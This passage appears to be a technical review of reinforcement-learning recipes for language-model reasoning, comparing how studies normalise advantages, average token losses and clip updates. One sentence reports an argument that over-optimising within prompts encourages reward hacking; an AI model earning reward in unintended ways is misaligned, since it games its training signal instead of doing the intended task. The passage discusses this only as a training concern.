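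Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that including a second training phase on answers without reasoning made a difference of 6.9 points, less than the gap between their best and worst seeds. But the comparison drew on 15 separately trained models, and the result held up in a permutation test, which reshuffles the labels to see how often chance would produce such a gap (p = 0.0008). They also found that some outcomes vary much less between seeds than accuracy does. Across the same three seeds, the typical length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, and the reasoning was always in Greek. An ablation that measures an outcome like response length may therefore need fewer runs than one that measures accuracy.

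The seven leave-one-out runs for ScaleRL also serve as rough repeats of one another. The small scatter in their asymptotes includes both the effects of the changes and random variation between runs. Unless the two happened to cancel, the random variation can't have been much larger than that scatter. This supports the error margin that Khatri and colleagues estimated from only three runs, at least for recipes as stable as these.

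## Whether to divide advantages by their standard deviation

The sweeps produced conflicting results on advantage normalisation. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that the choice of divisor clearly affected accuracy, while Khatri and colleagues found almost no effect. Most other tests with right-or-wrong rewards match Khatri and colleagues' result, as we might expect from the arithmetic. The choice matters much more when responses can earn partial credit or a length penalty, because dividing by a group's standard deviation can make a tiny penalty count as much as a large one.

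### The four options

Let μ be a mean reward and σ a standard deviation, with the subscript g for the group of responses to one prompt and B for the whole batch. The advantage of response i is then one of the following:

$$\text{GRPO: }\frac{R_i-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}\qquad\text{REINFORCE++: }\frac{R_i-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

$$\text{Lite PPO and ScaleRL: }\frac{R_i-\mu_g}{\sigma_B}\qquad\text{Dr. GRPO: }R_i-\mu_g$$

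GRPO puts all prompts on a common scale. According to Liu, Liu and colleagues, emphasising differences between responses to the same prompt keeps its learning signal reliable when rewards are sparse. They also report the argument for REINFORCE++ that optimising too hard within single prompts encourages reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) and hinders generalisation. Khatri and colleagues chose batch division for ScaleRL because they considered it theoretically sound and found it marginally better. Liu, Chen and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, object to dividing by σ_g because σ_g varies between prompts, so dividing by it changes how much each prompt counts.

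Lite PPO computes σ_B from the rewards, and ScaleRL computes it from the advantages after subtracting the group means. Either way, all responses in a batch share one divisor.

REINFORCE++ is the only option that subtracts the batch mean. Suppose half the responses in a batch are right, but a hard prompt has only one right response in eight. Before division, the right response gets +0.5 and each of the seven wrong ones gets −0.5. If all eight were wrong, each would still get −0.5, although the group contains no better response to learn from. The resulting updates cancel over many samples, but they add noise. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) compared three of the options on a search task. With the batch mean and standard deviation, query difficulty dominated the advantages and training achieved almost nothing. Subtracting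 the group mean without dividing by a standard deviation worked best.

### Eight responses

The other three options differ only in the divisor. Here are the advantages for a group of eight with rewards of 1 and 0. The last two columns give each group's total push on the model (the sum of its advantages, ignoring signs) relative to an evenly split group:

| Right responses | Advantages with group division (right, wrong) | Advantages without division (right, wrong) | Push with group division | Push without division |
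|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65, −0.38 | 0.875, −0.125 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.73, −0.58 | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1, −1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.38, −2.65 | 0.125, −0.875 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Group division therefore raises the relative weight of very hard and very easy prompts by about half, though they still count for less than evenly split prompts. Batch division multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, so its relative weights are those in the last column.

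In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one prompt points from its wrong responses towards its right ones. They also prove that its length is proportional to σ_g, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, if advantages are divided by σ_g, and to σ_g² if they aren't. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that σ_g is at least 0.24 in a group of up to 16 responses that has both right and wrong ones. The maximum is 0.5, so dividing by σ_g changes the relative weight of two prompts with groups like this by a factor of at most 2.1.

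Some implementations compute the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that, when one response in eight is right, its advantage is then 2.47 and that of each wrong response is −0.35, but the relative weights stay the same.

### The difficulty bias

Liu, Chen and colleagues call the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a question-level difficulty bias. They note that RL researchers commonly normalise advantages, but usually over a whole batch, which treats all prompts alike. Their experiments don't isolate this bias, because they removed division by the group's standard deviation and division by response length at the same time.

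For very large groups, there is an exact description of what the division does. If p is the model's chance of solving a prompt, Dr. GRPO maximises the average of p, while GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. The slope of that function is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows without limit towards 0 and 1. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising another's from 50% to 51%.

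Both averages are highest when the model solves every problem, so dividing by the standard deviation changes which prompts improve first. Someone who wants the highest average accuracy from a fixed budget has a reason not to divide, while someone who cares most about hard problems might prefer to.

With groups of eight, the effect is much smaller. If a model solves a prompt 5% of the time, all eight responses are wrong in 66% of groups, and those groups give no signal whatever the divisor. With those groups included, group division raises the prompt's expected weight by a factor of about 1.3 relative to a prompt the model solves half the time. The large-group formula gives a factor of 2.3. In groups with both right and wrong responses, 15% of responses are right on average, which overstates the model's 5% success rate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing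 by the standard deviation rescales the resulting error in the advantages but doesn't remove it.

Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates measured on Llama-3.1-8B, to estimate how much of the total update comes from problems that the model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. In very large groups, dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation raises that share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share was 14.3% without division and 17.0% with it. Division at that group size therefore moves less than 3% of the update from one set of prompts to another, which is unlikely to change accuracy much.

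In their simulation, the hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 when advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation and 0.88 when they weren't. But each of the 6,000 simulated prompts had its own adjustable parameter, so, unlike in a language model, progress on one couldn't help or harm another. Updates without division are also at most half as large, so unless the learning rate makes up for that, part of the gap comes from slower learning.

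### Why a batch-wide divisor changes little

Adam, a common optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's recent average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Doubling all the advantages doubles both the average and the estimate, so the step doesn't change. Adam also adds a small constant to the denominator, which could prevent exact cancellation when gradients are tiny, but Khatri and colleagues set it to 10⁻¹⁵. *SeeUPO* (2026) similarly argues, without reference to any optimiser, that a factor common to the whole batch leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas factors that vary between prompts can change it.

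The cancellation is incomplete in some recipes. If the loss includes a KL penalty, doubling the advantages halves the penalty's relative weight. A cap on the gradient's size can also take effect at one scale of the advantages and not at another.

A third exception arises when σ_B changes during training. As accuracy in the batch rises from 50% to 97%, the standard deviation of the rewards falls from 0.5 to 0.17, so batch division multiplies the advantages by about 6 instead of 2. With its usual settings, Adam averages its estimate of gradient size over roughly 1,000 steps. Without division, the gradients can therefore shrink faster than the estimate, which makes the steps smaller, as lowering the learning rate would. This could well help once the model has little left to learn from its training problems.

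### Why the two sweeps disagree

Liu, Liu and colleagues first tested removing the division by the standard deviation. On their easy training set, the model soon answered most problems correctly, and the standard deviation of the rewards fell quickly. Training was more stable there without the division, and the model was more accurate. On the hard set, the standard deviation stayed fairly high and the two versions did about equally well.

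They attribute the result on easy data to exploding gradients caused by dividing by a very small number. In a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1, however, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, so group-level division can at most triple an advantage. The explanation makes more sense for batch-level division, because a batch of 1,024 responses with one wrong answer has a standard deviation of 0.03. The caption of their plot does describe removing the standard deviation from batch-level normalisation. But their formula for the version without division subtracts the group mean, while their formula for batch-level normalisation subtracts the batch mean. If they followed both formulas, the test changed the baseline as well as the division, and the improvement may have come from the better baseline.

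Their second test kept the group mean and compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the batch's, on pretrained-only models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Batch division did clearly better, which they attribute to smaller gradients and therefore less excessive updates. This explanation is doubtful for very easy data, where batch division can make an advantage larger. If 97% of the answers in a batch are right, the only wrong response in a group of eight gets an advantage of −5.1 with batch division and −2.65 with group division. The explanation also fits poorly with their first test, where they blamed instability on a shrinking standard deviation.

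Khatri and colleagues, by contrast, saw little difference in their baseline between dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing at all. They also saw little difference between group and batch division in ScaleRL, but didn't test ScaleRL without any division.

Several differences between the studies might account for the conflict:

- **Concentrated rewards.** ScaleRL's pass rate on held-out problems levels off near 0.6, so its rewards never become as uniform as those on an easy training set. Under those conditions, Liu, Liu and colleagues' own result on hard data predicts that dropping the deviation will make little difference. This resolves the conflict over dropping it, but not the one over group and batch division, since they preferred batch division on hard data too.
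- **Reward scale.** Khatri and colleagues used rewards of +1 and −1, and Liu, Liu and colleagues used 1 and 0. Either divisor cancels this difference, and without division Adam mostly absorbs it. Liu, Liu and colleagues did report that batch normalisation gave steadier improvement with larger rewards. For right-or-wrong rewards, though, their formula yields the same advantages at every scale, so that result must come from random variation or some detail of the implementation.
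- **Filtering of uniform groups.** Once the group mean is subtracted, all-right and all-wrong groups have zero advantages with any of the three divisors. Dropping them can change σ_B, but that again rescales the whole batch alike. Khatri and colleagues' result also held both in the baseline, which kept uniform groups, and in ScaleRL, which drops them.
- **Group size.** Larger groups let group division shift the weights further. Khatri and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, twice as many as Liu, Liu and colleagues, so they should have seen the larger effect.

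None of these explains why batch division beat group division in one study and matched it in the other. The starting models might explain it, since Khatri and colleagues had already trained theirs on worked solutions, while Liu, Liu and colleagues used models that had only been pretrained. Chance is at least as plausible, because Liu, Liu and colleagues list only one seed in their configuration.

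### Other tests with right-or-wrong rewards

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, similarly compares normalising advantages within each group, normalising them within each minibatch (the part of a batch used for one gradient step), and not normalising them. It found no significant effect on test performance or on the growth of response length. Mistral then used minibatch normalisation for all its experiments.

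Two papers from October 2026 reached much the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) compared training with and without dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, using the same right-or-wrong reward, and found no clear advantage for either. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO scored 0.529 and 0.544 with two seeds, and standard GRPO scored 0.526 in a single run. The two Dr. GRPO scores differ by 0.015, which is more than their average lead of 0.0105 over GRPO. Dr. GRPO also treats response length differently from GRPO, so even a reliable lead wouldn't have shown the effect of the standard deviation alone.

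The main result in favor of dividing comes from *Learning to Correct* (2026), which trained models to solve mazes in up to two attempts. With groups of 16, dividing by the group's standard deviation sped up learning for all three training methods it compared. This may be because the extra weight on hard prompts helps early on, when successes are rare, but the comparison doesn't test this explanation.

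### Length penalties

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, found a case where group division does serious harm. They wanted reasoning models to give shorter answers without becoming less accurate. A wrong response received a reward of 0, and a right one received 1 − αf, where f lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the response's length relative to other right responses to the same prompt. α sets the strength of the length penalty, and they tried values from 0.05 to 0.4.

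Suppose that all the responses to a prompt are right and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is then 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. With group division, the shortest response gets an advantage of

$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt{3}\approx 1.73$$

for any α above zero. The value √3 depends on the even spread, but the cancellation does not. In an all-right group, the deviation and every distance from the mean are proportional to α, so α always drops out.

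With α at 0.05, for example, the shortest response would get an advantage of 0.025 without division, a twentieth of the 0.5 that a right answer gets in an evenly split group. Group division changes these advantages to 1.73 and 1, so being brief on a problem the model already solves counts for more than being right on one it solves half the time. Batch division keeps the intended ratio of one to twenty.

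When Arora and Zanette divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, response length fell rapidly and accuracy fell with it. Without the division, and with α at 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to MATH problems became 30% shorter and its accuracy dropped by only 1%. The distortion is much weaker in groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses, because the difference in reward between them accounts for most of the standard deviation. It should therefore get worse as a model improves and more of its groups contain only correct responses.

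This could help explain why a length penalty hurt JustRL so much, since JustRL uses group division. If seven correct responses get a reward of 1 and an eighth gets 0.9 for being too long, the eighth has an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer. ScaleRL uses batch division, and its asymptote hardly changed when Khatri and colleagues replaced interruptions with a length penalty. This explanation is a conjecture because the two recipes differ in many other ways, but running JustRL with the penalty and batch division would test it.

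### Partial credit and other graded rewards

The same cancellation occurs whenever a group contains only two different rewards. If k of G responses earn the higher reward, group division gives them an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and the others −√(k/(G − k)). Neither value depends on the size of the gap between the rewards. With two responses per prompt, the advantages are +1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal.

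*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* studies a reward with separate values for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which depend on how confident the user wants the model to be before it answers. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation led the trained model to abstain about equally often at every confidence target. Doubling the group size to 16 produced more groups with all three outcomes but did not solve the problem.

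Dividing by a group's standard deviation also discards information when rewards can take more than two values. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, although the gaps between rewards are ten times as large in the first group. If the rewards come from an imprecise grader, the differences in the second group may be mostly noise. In the paper's comparison, training without division improved faster and reached a higher peak reward. The undivided version multiplied advantages by a fixed factor of 6, which is equivalent to dividing every group's advantages by about 0.17.

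*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar benefit in training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to express its uncertainty accurately. Dropping the division raised the score by 0.06 on average across tasks.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also change the behaviour that training settles on. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a reward with a diversity bonus, under which a model should keep giving two different answers, each with a certain probability. With four responses per prompt, one answer's probability should in theory settle at 0.875 without division and at 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with division ended at 0.695.

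The effect isn't always visible with graded rewards, because it depends on how much the standard deviation varies between groups. In simulated control tasks, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* found that dividing by each group's standard deviation changed average scores by less than 0.003 at every batch size, except in a short version of a pendulum task. In two of the tasks, most groups had standard deviations within a factor of three of one another, so dividing by them caused little distortion.

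Some recipes with partial credit still use group division. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to operate desktop and web applications, with rewards from 0 to 1 for completing parts of a task. After supervised training and RL with group division, the larger model's success rate on the OSWorld-Verified benchmark rose from 62.2% to 72.6%. Group division can therefore work with partial credit, but the gain came from the whole recipe, so it doesn't show whether batch division would have done better.

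## How token losses are averaged

Loss aggregation, the rule for averaging per-token losses, determines how much a long response counts compared with a short one. The two main sweeps recommend the same formula under different names, but they disagree about which models benefit from it.

### Four rules

Suppose a batch has P prompts with G responses each. Let T be the length of a response in tokens and S the sum of its token terms, with subscripts for the prompt p and the response i. The main options are:

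$$\text{Response averaging: }\frac{1}{PG}\sum_{p,i}\frac{S_{p,i}}{T_{p,i}}\qquad\text{Prompt averaging: }\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\frac{\sum_i S_{p,i}}{\sum_i T_{p,i}}$$

$$\text{Batch averaging: }\frac{\sum_{p,i}S_{p,i}}{\sum_{p,i}T_{p,i}}\qquad\text{Constant division: }\frac{1}{PG}\sum_{p,i}\frac{S_{p,i}}{L}$$

L is a fixed number, such as the maximum response length. GRPO uses response averaging, the formula in *DAPO* uses prompt averaging, and Dr. GRPO uses constant division.

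If a prompt has one response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, response averaging gives each response half of the weight. The other three rules weight all 1,100 tokens equally, so the long response gets 91% of the weight.

Those three differ only when the batch contains more than one prompt. If a second prompt has two responses of 100 tokens each, the shares of the total weight are:

| Rule | Prompt 1, 1,000 tokens | Prompt 1, 100 tokens | Prompt 2, each response |
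|---|---|---|---|
| Response averaging | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Prompt averaging | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| Batch averaging or constant division | 77% | 8% | 8% |

Batch averaging therefore gives more weight to prompts that lead to long responses, often the harder ones. Dividing by a constant gives each prompt the same share of its batch's loss as batch averaging does, but makes the update larger for a batch of long responses than for a batch of short ones. The Adam optimiser largely cancels any scaling factor that is common to all gradients and changes slowly, so the two rules should behave similarly.

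### One formula with two names

Khatri and colleagues compared a "sample average", a "prompt average" and a "token average", which are response, prompt and batch averaging respectively. They preferred the prompt average and attributed it to DAPO. Liu, Liu and colleagues compared "sequence-level" with "token-level" loss, also citing DAPO, and their token-level formula is the same as Khatri and colleagues' prompt average. A reader who relied on the names would wrongly conclude that one study had rejected the rule the other recommends. Khatri and colleagues also describe DAPO's rule inconsistently in their appendix, as token-level in one place and prompt-level in another.

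More recent work adds further names. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, use the prompt-averaging formula, call it "token aggregation", and put Dr. GRPO in the same category. Many researchers train with the verl library or with code adapted from it, such as the functions in AgentScope's *Source code for trinity.algorithm.utils*, which define the options by what they compute. The names correspond as follows:

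| Rule | Khatri and colleagues | Liu, Liu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | verl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response averaging | sample average | sequence-level | sequence aggregation | seq-mean-token-mean |
| Prompt averaging | prompt average | token-level | token aggregation | – |
| Batch averaging | token average | – | – | token-mean |
| Constant division | – | – | token aggregation | seq-mean-token-sum-norm |

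Other libraries name the options after algorithms. In Swift's *Loss Types*, for example, the setting "grpo" selects response averaging.

### What the software computes

A paper's formula isn't enough to tell which averaging rule the experiment used, because training software splits a batch into microbatches that fit in memory and may average over the tokens of each one separately. The result then depends on how the batch is split. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* gives an example with two microbatches, one of 10 tokens and one of 6. The example code divides both loss sums by 16, so every token counts equally. If it divided each sum by that microbatch's own token count and averaged the two results, a token in the smaller microbatch would count 1.67 times as much as one in the larger. With one response per microbatch, this "token" averaging would be identical to response averaging.

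verl's function for averaging losses now accepts a token count for the whole batch, according to the current *Trainer Interface*. An earlier version received only a table of losses and a mask, so it could average only over the tokens passed in each call. For division by a constant L, verl defaults to the width of the table. That width can change, so the documentation advises setting L to keep the scale the same throughout training. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a training framework that uses one token count for all the microbatches in an update, so splitting the batch differently does not change the resulting weights.

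The three comparisons of averaging rules differ in how clearly they identify the rule:

- Khatri and colleagues released code for fitting curves, not for training. Their formula and their description agree, however, that every prompt contributes equally.
- Liu, Liu and colleagues used ROLL, an open-source library from Alibaba. Their published settings put four responses in a microbatch, which is half a group, and don't name an averaging rule. They describe the token-level loss as a sum over all tokens from all samples divided by the total count, which fits batch averaging better than their own formula.
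- Huang and colleagues trained with verl and describe token averaging as its default. That default, token-mean, does not group tokens by prompt, so their runs most likely used batch or microbatch averaging instead of the formula in their paper.

All three studies therefore compared response averaging with some form of token averaging, but the form may have differed between studies. The choice of form matters most when response lengths vary a lot between prompts.

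### The length-bias argument

Liu, Chen and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, argue against response averaging. In a group with equally many right and wrong responses, GRPO gives each right response an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Response averaging divides this advantage by the response's length, so each token in a wrong response gets −0.01 if the response has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. Tokens in right responses get +0.01 and +0.001 at the same lengths. Training therefore penalises long wrong responses less per token and rewards short right ones more, so the model should learn to keep its right answers short and let its wrong ones grow.

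Their mathematical argument is that the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$$

The gradient of the expected reward is the average of this sum multiplied by the advantage, with no division by T. Dividing by a constant only rescales the gradient, but dividing each response's term by its own length changes the gradient's direction. Prompt and batch averaging also depart from the exact gradient, because their divisors depend on the sampled responses. The departure should be small for a batch of several hundred responses, whose total length varies little relative to its mean, and larger for a group of eight.

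Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that the practice of dividing the loss by response length comes from pretraining. Pretraining software packs text into sequences of a fixed length, so averaging the loss over a sequence means dividing by a constant. In RL, the same line of code divides by a number that varies with the length of the response.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" tested Dr. GRPO on a pretrained-only Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using problems from the MATH dataset. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, responses grew more slowly, and wrong answers on the five test benchmarks were much shorter. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra maths pretraining showed a similar difference in length. The paper presents the benefit as saving tokens while maintaining accuracy, so these results are not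 evidence that dividing by a constant makes a model better at maths.

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, but that division scales the advantages of all responses to a prompt by the same factor, so it can't favour long wrong answers over short ones to the same prompt. It could affect length only by shifting weight between prompts. The length divisor is therefore the more likely cause, although a run that changed only the divisor would have been better evidence.

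### Results from the two sweeps

Liu, Liu and colleagues compared response and token averaging on the pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B. On the pretrained-only model, token averaging led to faster learning, higher peak accuracy and more robust training, especially on hard problems. On the instruction-tuned model, response averaging led to faster learning and higher final accuracy on most of the training sets. The researchers suggest that the instruction-tuned model already reasons stably, so weighting tokens equally is unnecessary and may disturb the structure of its answers.

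That explanation is vague, and the second result is less well supported than the first. Training improved the instruction-tuned models by only about 2%, which leaves little room for one rule to outperform another. As in this study's other comparisons, the evidence is a set of smoothed curves with one listed seed.

In Khatri and colleagues' baseline ablations, prompt averaging had the highest asymptote of the three rules. It beat batch averaging even though batch averaging is closer to the exact gradient of the expected reward, being nearly the same as the constant division supported by Liu, Chen and colleagues' argument. The exact gradient can be noisier, for instance when a few very long responses dominate it.

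In the full ScaleRL recipe, switching back to response averaging hardly changed the asymptote. Khatri and colleagues did not run ScaleRL with batch averaging, so it is unknown whether batch averaging would also reach a similar asymptote.

Matching the formulas removes one apparent conflict, since DAPO's formula did best in a setting from each sweep. But Khatri and colleagues trained their starting model on worked solutions before RL. In that respect it resembles the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B more than the pretrained-only one, so under Liu, Liu and colleagues' guideline, response averaging should have done better. In the baseline ablation, DAPO's formula beat it.

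### Balanced aggregation

Huang and colleagues propose that response lengths determine which rule wins. They argue that each rule has a weakness:

- Response averaging gives the tokens of long responses too little weight. This does more harm when lengths vary widely.
- Token averaging lets length upset the balance between right and wrong responses. This does more harm when wrong responses are much longer than right ones, or much shorter.

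The second weakness arises because the advantages in a group add up to zero. When every response has the same weight, the total upward push on right responses therefore equals the total downward push on wrong ones. Giving every token the same weight instead makes each push proportional to the average length of the responses it acts on. If wrong responses are twice as long as right ones, the update puts twice as much weight on discouraging wrong responses as on encouraging right ones.

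Their alternative, balanced aggregation, averages over tokens separately among the right and the wrong responses. For a group with k right responses, it uses

$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i\,\text{right}}S_i}{\sum_{i\,\text{right}}T_i}+\frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}S_i}{\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}T_i}$$

Here are the shares of the weight in a group of four, in per cent:

| Rule | Right, 100 tokens | Right, 300 tokens | Wrong, 600 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens |
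|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response averaging | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Token averaging | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Balanced aggregation | 12.5 | 37.5 | 18.8 | 31.3 |

The exact gradient of the expected reward sums over tokens, so it has the same imbalance that Huang and colleagues call a bias in token averaging. They therefore remove something that Liu, Chen and colleagues' derivation requires. Balanced aggregation also brings back part of the problem that Dr. GRPO was meant to fix. In the table, each token of a wrong response has a quarter of the weight of a token in a right one, only because wrong responses are longer on average. However, balanced aggregation does not favor long wrong responses over short wrong ones, and it may still make updates more stable in practice.

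### Testing the three rules

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens, and Qwen3-1.7B, with up to 8,192. They used the DAPO and Polaris problem sets and trained for 500 steps with 16 responses to each of 128 prompts. Only the averaging rule changed. The scores below are average accuracies over five maths benchmarks and one programming benchmark, in per cent, first at the peak and then at the last step:

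| Model and training set | Response averaging | Token averaging | Balanced aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that token averaging suits the Qwen2.5 model and response averaging the Qwen3 model. The table supports this only in part. Response averaging finished ahead on the Qwen2.5 model with DAPO's problems, and token averaging had the higher peak on the Qwen3 model with Polaris. Token averaging also beat response averaging on the Qwen3 model in three of four comparisons of how often at least one of eight answers was right.

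Balanced aggregation has the best accuracy in five of the eight comparisons, and its advantage is mainly at the end of training. Averaged over the four settings, peak accuracy is 41.9% for response averaging, 42.1% for token averaging and 42.2% for balanced aggregation. Last-step accuracy is 39.3%, 38.4% and 40.2%, respectively. Teams that keep their best checkpoint would therefore gain very little from balanced aggregation, though it might help those that want to train for longer, because accuracy declines less after the peak.

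The study doesn't report how much results vary between seeds. Fu and colleagues found a standard deviation of about half a point between runs on a similar six-benchmark average, using four times as many answers per question as this study. With that much variation, two runs of the same recipe could easily differ by a point, which is more than most of the peak differences in the table. The gaps of about 3 points at the last step are harder to attribute to noise, but deteriorating runs probably vary more than stable ones.

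Huang and colleagues also plot the training loss of the Qwen2.5 model. It stayed near zero with response averaging and balanced aggregation but drifted well above zero with token averaging, which they interpret as confirming their theory. However, the drift follows from how the loss is calculated. Before an update, the ratio ρ is 1, so the loss is minus the weighted average of the advantages. Under response averaging this is always zero, and under token averaging it is positive whenever wrong responses are longer. In the group of four above, with advantages of +1 and −1, token averaging would give a loss of 0.6. The plot therefore confirms that wrong responses were longer but is not evidence that this harmed the model.

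### Whether length explains the disagreement

The more direct evidence for this account is that response lengths varied more in the Qwen2.5 model, while the length gap between right and wrong responses was generally larger in the Qwen3 model. These patterns match the averaging rule that Huang and colleagues report as better for each model. But with only two models, any other difference between them would fit the results equally well, including size, earlier training and the limit on response length.

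This account could explain Liu, Liu and colleagues' results. They observed that weaker models often keep writing aimlessly after giving an answer, until they reach the length limit. If their pretrained-only model did this more than the instruction-tuned one, its response lengths would have varied more, which should favour token averaging. Response length might also be a better guide to which averaging method to use than the label "pretrained-only". Liu, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models with that label readily answer questions without a chat template, much as an instruction-tuned model would. However, Liu, Liu and colleagues plotted only average response lengths, so their paper doesn't show whether the variation in length, and the difference in length between right and wrong responses, differed between the models as the account requires.

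It could also explain why the rule mattered in Khatri and colleagues' baseline but not in ScaleRL. Fewer of ScaleRL's responses hit the length limit, so their lengths may have been more uniform, which would have made the weights from the different averaging rules more similar. But the baseline's general instability is an equally good explanation, and it also explains the results for components unrelated to length.

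A deeper problem is that the theory gives no threshold for when length variation outweighs the gap in length between right and wrong responses. The two usually rise together, because the gap itself adds to the variation. For example, responses that reach the length limit increase the variation, which favours token averaging, but they are also often wrong, which widens the gap and favours response averaging. Without a threshold, the theory is compatible with either outcome in Khatri and colleagues' baseline, so it does not yet explain why the sweeps disagree.

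A better test would keep the model fixed and change only the response lengths, for instance by training on sets of problems of similar difficulty that need either short or long solutions. If the better averaging rule changed as predicted across several seeds, length would be a much more convincing explanation. An easier first step would be to compute both length statistics from any saved responses from the existing sweeps.

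## Clipping, KL penalties, entropy and length control

Advantage normalisation and loss aggregation determine how strongly each token affects the model's update, and regularisers limit the resulting changes. Clipping limits how far one batch of responses can move a token's probability, while a KL penalty limits how far the whole run can move the model from a reference model. An entropy bonus rewards varied choices, and length controls handle responses that exceed the token budget. Any of these can keep a run from breaking down, but it is harder to show that one of them improves a run that would have stayed stable without it.

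### What clipping lets through

DAPO's looser version of clipping, called clip-higher, gives the ratio ρ separate lower and upper limits. One token then contributes

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\,\hat A\big)$$

Ordinary two-sided clipping uses the same number for both limits, usually 0.2. The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the advantage times the gradient of the token's log-probability, multiplied by a weight w:

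$$w_{\mathrm{clip}}=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }\hat A>0\text{ and }\rho>1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}}\\0&\text{if }\hat A<0\text{ and }\rho<1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}}\\\rho&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad w_{\mathrm{CISPO}}=\min(\rho,\varepsilon_{\max})$$

Here are the weights for a token in a right response that had a probability of 0.01 when the model generated it:

| Probability now | Ratio ρ | Two-sided, 0.2 | Clip-higher, 0.28 | CISPO, cap of 5 |
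|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.0125 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In correct responses, clip-higher affects only tokens with probability ratios between 1.2 and 1.28. In wrong responses, both clipped losses stop lowering a token's probability once it has fallen by a fifth, while CISPO keeps lowering it with a weight that shrinks along with the ratio.

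Khatri and colleagues give a formula for GSPO's whole-response ratio that divides the response's new probability by its old one. If each of 10,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.001, the whole-response ratio would be about 22,000. GSPO as originally published would then take the 10,000th root, which brings the ratio back to 1.001. This is why its clipping limits are so close to 1.

### Where to set the limit

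Khatri and colleagues found that raising the upper clipping bound in the DAPO loss increased the asymptote up to a best range, then lowered it. CISPO's results were similar across caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO did poorly with clipping limits around 10⁻⁴, the size its developers recommend, but worked well at 4 × 10⁻³ and 5 × 10⁻³.

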